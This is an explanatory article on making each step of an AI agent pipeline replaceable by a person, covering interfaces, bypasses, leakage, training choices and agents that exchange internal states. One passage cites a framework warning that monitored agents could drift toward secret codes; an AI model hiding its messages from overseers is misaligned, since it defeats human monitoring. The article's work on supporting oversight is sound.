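# Designing AI agent pipelines so that a person can replace any step

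## What it means for a person to be able to replace a step

An AI agent pipeline carries out a job as a chain of steps, each producing something that a later step uses. Many commercial AI systems work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with case studies, found that predefined workflows dominate among deployed agents. One agent in its case studies always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, but has freedom within each task. Practitioners said in interviews that they build agents this way to keep control and to let experts oversee the work.

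In some pipelines, a person can do a step instead of the machine, and every later step still runs properly on what the person produced. An overseer can then check a step by redoing it, find which step ruined a result, or correct a run partway through. Even a pipeline with a tidy diagram can go wrong, or carry on exactly as before, when a person does one of its steps.

A *step* is a part of a pipeline whose input and output the designer has written down. The *interface* is everything that passes from one step to the next, including things the designer never wrote down. A *swap* means replacing a step's output with a person's output and running the rest of the pipeline on that.

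For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. The shop's agent has five steps.

| Step | Declared input | Declared output |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current policy | The customer's message, the shop's policy files | The rule that applies |
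| Extract the facts of the order | The customer's message, the order record | Order number, item, price paid, delivery date, reason for return |
| Compute the amount | The rule, the facts | A sum in euros |
| Issue the refund | The sum, the order number | A payment confirmation |
| Write the e-mail | The item, the sum, the payment confirmation | A message to the customer |

Say a customer wants to return a kettle that cost him €60, tax included, and arrived 20 days ago. The rule gives a full refund within 30 days of delivery, so the agent should refund €60 and e-mail him to say so. An employee who replaces the step that decides the amount reads the rule and the facts, writes down €60, and leaves the payment and the e-mail to the agent.

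### Reading, approving, editing, producing

People who say that an agent keeps a human in the loop may mean that the person has any of four powers. An employee might be able to read the amount that the agent computed, to approve or reject it, or to edit it, for example from €50 to €60. Or the agent might show her the rule and the facts without an amount and let her work out the number herself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, and some of the levels match these powers fairly well. An observer can only watch the agent's activity logs and press an emergency stop. An approver gets involved when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. A collaborator can change the agent's work freely and take it over at any point. The paper includes the question of how to prevent meaningless approvals at the approver level.

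Approving or rejecting an agent's output gives a person little control, even if she pays attention. An employee who rejects an agent's figure of €50 has told it that something is wrong, but she still depends on it for the right figure. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before they needed a human to intervene. This doesn't show how closely people supervised the agents, because an intervention could be a click on "approve" or an hour's work.

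Editing and producing are harder to tell apart, because in both cases a person supplies a value and the later steps run on it. They differ in what the person saw first. An editor starts from the machine's answer and may leave it alone if it looks plausible. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in all. People classified e-mails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sorted pictures of sparrows into two species. Some worked alone and some saw an AI model's answer. Others could also read the features behind the answer, such as "time pressure" in an e-mail, and a last group could change those features and watch the answer update.

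Reading the features helped people even without editing them. On e-mails that the model got wrong, people who could read the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. But about a third of the people who could edit the features never did. No group filled in the features on a blank form, so the study did not test how well the same people would have done at producing the features themselves.

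For a step to be replaceable, a person must be able to produce its output themselves. For example, an employee who can work out an amount from the rule and the facts can also edit the machine's amount, and her answer is independent evidence about whether the machine's is right.

Some commercial agents partly support replacing a step with a person. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a "Take Over" button in Manus that lets the user operate the agent's computer for a while and then return control. This is looser than replacing a step, because the agent gets back the state of a computer, including any open tabs, rather than an output with a declared form and meaning.

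The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can disregard, override or reverse its output and can stop the system. This is narrower than being able to replace any step, because it covers only the whole system's output. As of December 2026, the article does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A refund agent would probably fall outside the Annex III list. The law firm Arthur Cox, writing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system whose purpose is not on that list is not high-risk under Annex III.

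### Three conditions

A step is replaceable when all of the following hold:

1. A person can do the step from its declared input.
2. No information bypasses the step. Whatever the step is there to settle reaches later steps through its declared output and in no other way.
3. A correct replacement does not make the final result worse.

A person can easily compute the amount, because the rule and the facts fit on one screen and the arithmetic is simple. It is less certain that a person can replace the model in extracting the facts. Suppose the customer mentioned in a chat last week that the kettle arrived cracked. The model still has access to that chat, but the declared input contains only today's message and the order record. Working from the declared input, the employee will correctly write "changed his mind" where the model writes "damaged". The designer has to either declare the chat as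 an input or remove it from what the model receives.

To issue the refund, a person needs no information beyond the order number and the amount, but she also needs permission to move money. She has to take over before the agent pays, because if both of them pay, the customer is refunded twice.

A bypass can happen at the e-mail step. Developers often join two agents by passing the whole conversation from one to the next. In OpenAI's software kit, for example, a "handoff" transfers both control and the latest conversation state to another agent. If the refund agent worked this way, the e-mail step would receive the employee's €60 along with the earlier messages in which the model had calculated €50. The shop might then pay €60 but tell the customer to expect €50.

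Some information can bypass a step without harm. For example, the item's name goes from the facts to the e-mail without passing through the amount step, but the e-mail step can't calculate a refund from the name alone. If it also received the rule and the price, it could compute its own amount and use it instead of the employee's.

An intermediate output can also carry information beyond its stated meaning, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the same training leads the fact step to write "60.00" when the order record is clear and "60" when it is not, and the amount step to pay less when it receives "60". An employee who takes over the fact step and types "60" then lowers the refund without knowing it. Leakage undermines a swap much as a bypass does, but it is harder to spot because the arrows on the diagram are still correct.

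A correct replacement can do harm after an ordinary engineering fix. The fact step should report the price paid, but it reads the wrong column of the order record and reports the price before tax, €50. Somebody notices that refunds are too low and makes the amount step add 20%, which corrects every refund. Then an employee replaces the fact step and enters the true price, €60. The amount step still adds 20%, so the shop pays €72.

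*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines *intervention harm* as the expected error after a correct replacement minus the expected error before it, so a positive number means the correction hurts on average. The average matters because two mistakes can cancel by luck in a single run, and fixing one of them then spoils the result without revealing much about the design. The tax error, by contrast, would spoil every order. The definition also assumes that someone can measure how bad a final result is, which is easy for a sum of money but harder for the tone of an e-mail.

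In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had online workers correct the parts of an image-captioning system and then reran it. Their method assumes that the system is modular, with clearly defined inputs and outputs for each component, and that people can interpret those inputs and outputs.

The three conditions are stricter than this, because interpreting an output is easier than producing one. One component of the captioning system took a list of words and generated the 500 most likely captions, each with a numerical score. Anyone can read a caption and strike it out if it makes no sense, and the workers did so for the captions most likely to matter. But a person could not write 500 captions with the right scores, and so could not replace the component, even though it satisfies both assumptions.

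A modular system can also contain a bypass. In the captioning system, the first component listed the contents of the picture, but the last component picked the best caption by comparing the candidates with the image itself, so it did not have to rely on that list. The designers disclosed this, but the last component could still override a worker's correction to the list based on what it found in the image.

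Neither assumption rules out harmful corrections. Nushi and colleagues observed that fixing one component can make the final caption worse, and they count this among the effects their method is meant to uncover. Allowing harmful corrections is reasonable when engineers are deciding what to repair next, but it is a defect for an overseer who has to correct a live run.

### Where the steps come from, and how they learn

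The refund agent is an *agent scaffold*, an ordinary program that calls a language model, stores its outputs and runs its tools. In OpenAI's guide, the core of such a program is a loop that calls the model until it returns a final output or a reply with no tool call. The order of work can be much stricter. *pAI/MSc* (2026) presents a scaffold for machine-learning theory research that runs 23 specialist agents in a fixed sequence of stages, although the content they generate varies from run to run. Scaffolds make it convenient for a person to replace a step, because much of what passes between steps is stored text that the person can overwrite.

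*Factored cognition* is an idea about reasoning more than about software. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, describes it as splitting a sophisticated task into many small, mostly independent ones. For example, reviewing the studies on iron supplements becomes a search for papers and then short questions about each paper: was it a randomised trial, and were the participants similar to the person asking?

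A *concept bottleneck model* applies a similar division inside a machine-learning model. The first part, g, takes a picture x of a bird and predicts concepts that people have named, such as a striped chest. The second part, f, predicts the species from those concepts alone, so the prediction is y = f(g(x)). A user who disagrees about the chest can substitute her own list of concepts, c̃, and the answer becomes f(c̃). She has then replaced the first step of a two-step pipeline. Named concepts often leave out something that the task requires, so, as Verghese and colleagues explain, several later designs add a side channel that deliberately bypasses the concepts and connects the picture to the answer. This channel can raise accuracy.

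What a step does depends on its training as well as its place in the diagram. In 2022 Ought described a spectrum of ways to train such systems, from *outcome supervision*, which uses only a system's final results, to *process supervision*, which uses judgements of its individual steps.

One of Ought's examples is a system that answers questions. In the outcome-based version, a single neural network maps questions to answers, perhaps with document retrieval trained jointly with it. The process-based version has one network that turns the question into web searches, another that picks relevant extracts from the results, and another that condenses a long answer into a summary. Each learns from people who demonstrate its task or give feedback on attempts at it. Ought also describes an intermediate version, which keeps the separate steps but lets the search step learn whatever queries lead to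 highly rated final answers. Ought's example of this is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions.

These versions differ in what a person can replace. In the process-based system, the search step has learned from people writing queries, so a person's query resembles its usual output. The outcome-based system may have no query to replace. The version in between has a query that a person could overwrite, but training rewarded only the final answer, so the query may no longer resemble anything a person would type.

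*End-to-end training* adjusts all the steps together to improve the final result. It usually accompanies outcome supervision, but a pipeline can have one without the other. In the in-between version, for example, the search step learns from outcomes while the steps around it learn from people. Ought's example of a system trained fully end to end is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. MuZero has one network that turns observations into an internal state, another that predicts the next state after an action, and another that estimates how good a state is and what to do in it. Because training optimised the networks jointly for reward and for consistency with one another, the states that pass between them need not mean anything to a person, even though the arrangement resembles a pipeline with a model of the world in the middle. A chess master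 could not replace the middle network, however well she foresaw the next position, because she could not write that position in the form the next network uses.

The shop has the same choice. It could have accountants grade the amounts and lawyers grade the choice of rule, or it could train all five steps together on how rarely refunds turn out wrong. Training them together would probably score better on that measure, and Ought expects strong pressure towards this kind of optimisation. But it would give full marks to a fact step that leaves out the tax and an amount step that adds it back, because the refund would still be correct.

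## Dividing a task into steps a person can do

The refund agent's five steps follow the way a clerk would handle a refund anyway. Most tasks offer less guidance, and the designer has to decide where to cut. A designer can proceed like this:

1. Pick a piece of the task that makes sense alone, so that someone could tell whether it went well without knowing how the whole job ended.
2. Write down its input and its output.
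3. Give the input, and nothing else, to a person who hasn't seen the rest of the work, with a time limit of, say, ten minutes.
4. If she can't finish, split the piece again, or add whatever she was missing to the declared input.

The trial with a real person is easy to skip, but a designer who tries the step herself is a poor substitute because she already knows the history and will fill gaps in the input without noticing. The time limit depends on when people will need to take over. Someone who takes over a step while a customer waits may have two minutes, while an auditor may have a day.

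### A literature review in steps

With inputs and outputs added, Ought's review of the studies on iron supplements looks like this for a user who is deciding whether to take them:

| Step | Declared input | Declared output |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | The user's request, age, sex and latest blood test | The exact question, and what would settle the decision |
| Search | The exact question | A list of candidate papers |
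| Screen one paper | The exact question, the user's details, the paper | Yes or no to each test: relevant question, similar people, randomised trial or pooled analysis of trials, low risk of bias, no glaring criticisms |
| Write the answer | The papers that passed every test | A summary that explains the evidence |
| Relax the question, if no paper passed | The exact question, the reasons for each failure | A broader question, which goes back to the search |

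Suppose the designer hands the screening step to a nurse and gives her ten minutes. She can see from the abstract whether the paper reports a randomised trial. She can also tell whether the participants resemble the user, but only because the user's details are in the input.

She will probably get stuck on the risk of bias, which takes an expert some time to judge. The designer can split that test into smaller questions, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many people dropped out, and add a step that turns the answers into a rating. The test for glaring criticisms needs its own search, because other scientists' criticisms of a paper are not in the paper itself.

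A person can easily write the answer from three papers but could not do it in ten minutes from sixty. The designer could have one step summarise each group of papers and another combine those summaries into a shorter one.

### Letting the system choose the steps

The designer doesn't have to split every task in advance. Ought points out that splitting a task is itself a task, so the system can do it while it runs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes two operations that a model would need to learn. *Decompose* asks for answers to a set of simpler tasks. *Respond* takes those answers, if there are any, and answers the original task. A system that can do both can keep splitting until each task is small enough to answer directly, then combine the answers level by level to answer the original task.

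In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested task division on a small scale by having AI agents multiply large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the results. Others voted on which proposal to use, and a third group solved the smallest problems. With enough votes on each decision, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

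When a system works this way, the split is an output like any other. It is a list of smaller tasks and a rule for combining them, and a person can write a different list. She should look at the split early, because the wrong tasks will produce a wrong result even if each one is done correctly. Nobody has tried the new steps on a person beforehand, so the instructions for splitting have to include the designer's test by requiring each task to name its input and output and to make sense to a reader who has seen nothing else.

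### People working in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, Ought tested how well people could solve problems in pieces. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a game built on Project Euler, a set of math puzzles that require a computer program. A player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles and solved four of them in 48 hours of work.

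This result looks worse than it is, because 48 hours for 40 puzzles is only 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. A lone programmer with the same time would also have left some unfinished. Goldhaber and Evans did not run that comparison, and conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. Ought (2018) described its experiments of that period as exploratory, and did not intend them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

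Designers can learn more from how the turns failed than from the score. The longest chain had 41 players and never reached the answer, probably because no one fixed a mistake in one line of code. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This participant made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained job. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write without knowing the puzzle.

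The prime test has a clear input and output, but the relay as a whole did not, because each player's input was everything earlier players happened to write down.

### People judging one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) fixed the structure in advance and had people judge steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw only one step. Some judged whether the main claim followed from the smaller ones, and others whether a smaller claim followed from its quotations. The procedure accepted a main claim only if every step beneath it passed.

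Ought analysed 2,722 judgements about 49 reviews. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full structure, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This result is encouraging but fragile, because Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data. The share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% at the best setting to 60% at another reasonable one. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

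At a middle setting, the procedure wrongly accepted nine claims. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that some necessary evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected that excitement to its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent. A designer who wants people to check steps should let them write "this is missing" in their own words.

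### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used factored cognition on a much larger scale, training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and a person would have had to read the whole novel to check a summary of it. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so few people would need this method just to get a summary, but it is still a good example of how to make every step in a large task doable by a person.

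An ordinary program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined about ten summaries, the model summarised the result, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each step also received earlier summaries from the same level, to give the model some context from the story so far.

Human labelers wrote example summaries for single steps or chose the better of two summaries. They judged a summary only against that step's own input, and training rewarded the model for each summary separately. As a result, a person could do any step by reading a few pages and writing a paragraph, and could trace a fact in the final summary back to the original text. Training directly on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each human judgement.

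Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of seven. The best model scored six on just over 5% of its summaries and five on just over 15%. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones and often read like lists of events.

Some of the mistakes came from how the text was divided. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person doing the step from the same passage could easily have written the same thing, and a labeler who had read nothing else might have approved it. The step met the condition that a person can do it from its declared input, but the input didn't include enough of the chapter to get the answer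 right.

Adding context would fix that mistake. A summary is harder to fix when resentment builds through dozens of small details in the book, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary. Similarly, a step that reads the third chapter of a detective story can't identify which object will matter in the last one. Wu and colleagues found that even moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries significantly.

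### How errors compound

Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. If any mistake makes a chain fail, and each of its 20 steps is right 98% of the time when its input is right, the chain succeeds with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 100 steps, the probability falls to 13%.

If a person takes over one of the 20 steps and does it perfectly, the chance of success rises only from 67% to 68%. She helps much more if she knows which step went wrong.

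The calculation underestimates the pipeline's accuracy if the steps tend to fail on the same cases. If every step in a refund pipeline fails on the same 2% of orders, the whole pipeline is right 98% of the time, as often as each step.

Meyerson and colleagues reduced the compounding of errors by voting on each step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move. The call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled several answers for each step and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

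The effect of such a vote is easy to calculate when one right answer competes with one wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a single sample is right, and k the lead needed to win. The right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This is because every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and which is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Every sequence can be paired this way, so the total probabilities of the two outcomes have the same ratio.

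With p = 0.98 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about 8.5 times in a million. The 20-step chain succeeds 99.98% of the time instead of 67%, using a little over three samples per step. At the same accuracy, a chain of a million steps would almost always fail with k = 3 but would succeed more than 99% of the time with k = 5. The necessary lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

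Small steps also make voting practical, because two samples count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if each sample gets a move right 98% of the time, voting on blocks of 100 moves takes about seven times as much computation as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 takes several hundred million times as much.

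All this assumes that samples of the same step fail independently. A model that is right 98% of the time might have a 2% chance of error on any case, or it might misread 2% of cases the same way every time. Voting nearly eliminates the first kind of error but doesn't reduce the second, because every sample gives the same wrong answer.

The Hanoi experiment had both kinds of error. In two trial runs over 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, some steps had much higher error rates than others. One took 18 rounds of voting because several samples mistook a disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top and made the same illegal move. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. They also suggest rewording the prompt or using different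 models. A person's answer could also help, because a person is unlikely to misread the pegs in the same way.

A person with a drawing of the pegs can do any one of these steps, but at ten seconds a move, she would need about four months without sleep to do them all. The experiment also provides little evidence about harder tasks, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left mostly to future work. Voting is also harder to apply to something like a summary, because two good summaries almost never match word for word.

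### Are people bad at dividing problems?

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing hard intellectual problems and that everyday work already proves it. Companies have strong reasons to split work well, yet they still spend much of their effort on coordination. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than one person who knows both, even though people have had centuries to solve this problem. He also cited Ought's relay, in which, according to one participant, players mostly repeated each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle in a single turn.

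Wentworth was criticizing a specific plan to make very powerful AI safe by building it out of huge numbers of small, human-like steps. That plan requires nearly every important problem to be divisible, because a single indivisible part can make the whole fail. Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, such as production-line work.

Other researchers replied that the comparison with companies is misleading because employees have their own interests, and much of economics attributes the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts between those interests. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people who broadly want the same thing still have plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter added that even people who trust each other often don't know how much a request will burden somebody else. This seems right, and it applies to software too. A step that extracts facts has no competing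 interests, but it still lacks information about which facts a later step will need.

A better reply is that every step can run on a copy of the same model. A company has to teach its working methods to each employee, while a designer can work out an elaborate method once and use it in every step. Wentworth accepted this point but thought researchers should test it on people before relying on it. One critic had predicted the relay's poor results and blamed the ten-minute limit, expecting better results from half-hour turns. Not all of the relay's successes came from a lone solver. Goldhaber and Evans describe a puzzle on which players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer.

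Wentworth's argument is a good reason to avoid tiny steps, but a weaker reason to give up on replaceable ones. A step can take longer than ten minutes and come with context. If drafting a contract requires the owner's wishes and the lawyer's knowledge together, the designer can make it one step that takes a lawyer two days and includes a long interview in its input. A person can still replace that step, and she needs to do only that step, so it doesn't matter whether a crowd of strangers could have done the whole job. However, larger steps give an overseer fewer places to check, and each check takes longer.

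### Steps that no person can do

Sometimes a person could not finish a step even with a generous time limit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish, and writing such a proof would take far longer.

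Yet within a day other people had established that the proof is correct. People had to understand only the statement being proved, because programs could check the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

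This worked because somebody could define success exactly, in a form short enough for experts to read. The check then consisted of a vast number of simple operations, none of which required trust in Claude or Alpöge. Many tasks can be only partly checked this way. If a model plans a route for a delivery van, a dispatcher can confirm that it reaches every address on time, but she may not be able to confirm that it is the shortest. No one can write an exact definition of a good summary of a novel, so a person has to judge it. A proof checker rejects a proof with a gap in it, but Ought's experiment showed how easily people overlook a gap in an argument.

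Being able to verify a step also gives people less control than being able to replace it. If the Lean checkers had rejected the proof, nobody could have written a correct one to pass on. But people may be able to replace smaller parts. A long Lean proof contains many lemmas, or intermediate results, and later parts of the proof rely on what a lemma states, not on how it was proved. A mathematician could therefore write her own proof of a lemma she is able to prove and leave the rest unchanged.

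Whether a check is enough depends on how the result will be used next. A program that depends only on the hypothesis being true can use the checkers' verdict, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere also needs an explanation of the proof, which, as Torres notes, the checks do not provide.

When a pipeline contains a step beyond human ability, the designer can have a person do the step before it, which is to state what the machine has to achieve. Mistakes in that statement are serious. Suppose the shop asks a model to prove that its refund software never pays out more than the price in the order record. Even if the proof is flawless, customers will lose money if the recorded price excludes tax.

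## Deciding what passes between steps and how a run is paused

After dividing a task into steps, a designer has to decide what each step passes to the next. A person can replace even an easy step only if she can write its output in the form the next step needs, and if the next step receives her version instead of the machine's. Agent pipelines mostly use four kinds of interface.

| What passes | Can a person read it? | Can she write it? | Can she know that nothing else reaches the next step? |
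|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields, such as an order number and a sum | Yes | Yes, by filling in a form | Yes, if the program builds the next step's input from these fields alone |
| Free text, such as a summary | Yes | Yes, but the next step may misread it | Only partly, because wording can carry unstated information |
| The full conversation history | Yes, if it is short enough | She can add to it, but can't easily recreate it | No, because it includes the earlier steps' working |
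| Internal model states | No | No | No |

### Fields, text and conversation history

A typed field holds one kind of value, such as a date or a sum of money. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent, similar to the refund agent, that needs details of a customer's order while it diagnoses a fault. The full order history would add more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to its input. A separate agent can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, such as the order's status and date. Anthropic recommends this because irrelevant text makes a model's answers worse. Short fields also suit a person, who can read two of them in seconds and type them almost as fast.

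Typed fields prevent a bypass only if the program builds the next step's input from those fields alone. A designer can test this by entering an unusual amount by hand, say €51.37, and searching everything the e-mail step receives for the machine's own figure. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) automated a related check in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, for systems that look up documents before answering. Every stage in their framework has typed inputs and outputs, and tests confirm that changing the method at one stage doesn't alter the state of its neighbours.

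A clean interface between stages doesn't make their effects independent. Levy and colleagues combined three techniques whose separate gains in search quality added up to 47%, but the combined pipeline gained only 17%. Some of the techniques seemed to duplicate each other's filtering.

Free text is more flexible but easier to misread. According to Yan (2025) in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, many coding agents in 2024 used a large model to describe a change to a file in words and a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. A programmer who replaced the large model would have faced the same problem. Developers mostly solved it by having one model do both jobs, which removed the interface between them.

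In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent sends instructions to several subagents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the lead agent at first wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Course slides from UT Austin describe these items as a contract with four fields. A person replacing a subagent could work from the same contract.

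Most interfaces should probably have both typed fields for anything that a later step calculates with or acts on, and a text field for whatever the designer didn't foresee. For example, an employee who extracts the facts of an order needs somewhere to write that the kettle gave the customer an electric shock. However, text can carry more than its stated meaning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian risk framework, warns that monitoring the messages agents send could even push the agents towards secret codes if the overseer's rules conflict with the agents' objectives.

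After an employee adds her €60, the conversation history still contains the model's €50. Telling the next step to ignore the old figure may work most of the time, but deleting the messages that contain it is safer. The program can cut the history back to just before the replaced step and then add her output.

### Agents that exchange internal states

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built many systems in which agents pass each other the numbers from their internal computation instead of text. Normally, one agent turns the result of its computation into text, and the next agent reads that text and computes its own internal representation.

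Many of them pass a *key-value cache*. As a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. It stores them so that it can use the token later without processing it again. An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as if it had already processed everything the other agent read and generated.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced one such system, LatentMAS. As *SkillMem* (2026) describes it, the agents may act as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a writer of the final answer, and only the last produces language. A person can't properly replace any of them. In place of the planner, she could read the question and make a plan, but she couldn't write it as a cache. In place of the writer, she could give a final answer, but she couldn't base it on the earlier agents' work because she couldn't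 read it. She would have both problems if she replaced the critic or the refiner.

The main advantages of passing internal states instead of text are speed and detail. Liu (2026) surveys 18 methods in *Beyond tokens* and explains that with text, the sender has to produce a message one token at a time and the receiver has to process it all again. Each token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas the internal state behind it typically consists of at least 4,096 numbers, which can also reflect the model's uncertainty and the alternatives it considered. This comparison overstates the advantage of internal states, because a text message can have as many tokens as it needs, and the number of values in a state doesn't show how much useful information it contains.

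*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that LatentMAS was more accurate and faster than both single models and teams that communicate in text, used fewer tokens, and needed no extra training. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents can pass on only selected parts of the cache and still perform nearly as well on reasoning, knowledge and coding tests.

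It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from communication. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran LatentMAS with two small models and intervened on the message just before it reached the agent that writes the answer. That agent received the real message, no message, or a message about a different problem from the same test. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the real message raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message, while a message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33 points. Only the remaining 6.67 points came from the message's information about the problem being solved.

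With the larger model, the real message added 10 points and a message about the wrong problem added 8.13, so the content may have contributed nothing. On easier arithmetic problems, a wrong message made the smaller model 6.17 points worse, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. The net loss of one point hid both effects. The samples are small, and the experiment did not compare internal states with text. Still, it shows a practical disadvantage of internal states for overseers, who would notice at once if a text message was about the wrong problem.

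Most companies couldn't use these methods in 2025 because the methods require access to the internals of both models. In 17 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, the agents used closed models. *Agent Primitives* (2026) tested only agents that all ran the same model. Many agents also don't need to respond quickly. In the survey part of *Measuring Agents in Production*, 66% of deployed agents were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond.

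Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work. Liu also says the field has settled on text for things like final answers, but on internal states for messages between agents. This division is wrong for replaceable steps, because a person who replaces an agent has to read and write those messages.

A designer could send a readable summary along with the internal state. This would help people follow the run, but if a person corrected the summary, the next agent would still have the old state. The program would have to withhold the state whenever a person takes over, and the designer would have to check that the next agent works well from text alone.

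Even a pipeline that communicates in text can pass internal states by accident. Programs often reuse caches to save time, which is harmless if the model would have computed the same values from the declared input. But the cached values for a token depend on the tokens before it, so if one agent writes a summary and the program reuses that agent's cache for it, the cache carries traces of everything the agent had read.

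### Giving a person exactly the step's input

A person who takes over a step should receive the same information as the machine. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) explains why with the example of a self-driving car in which one component detects cars, another detects pedestrians, and a third plans a path from their outputs. To judge whether the planner is as good as a person, engineers should ask the person to plan a path from those two outputs, without seeing the camera images.

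A person who saw the images might steer around a ladder in the road. The planner would then look incompetent, although no planner could avoid a ladder missing from its input.

Ng also uses this rule to find flaws in the design. Suppose each component does as well as a person with the same input, but the car drives much worse than a person who can see the road. Then the planner must be missing some information, such as the lane markings. Ng would add a component to detect them. Giving the planner the raw images could also work in theory, but it would make the planner's task much more complex and create the same kind of bypass as in the image-captioning system.

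The shop can apply the same rule to refunds. If an employee looks up the customer's account and learns that he has returned four kettles this year, she may refuse a refund that the machine was right to approve given the information it had. Comparing their answers would then not show how well the machine does the step.

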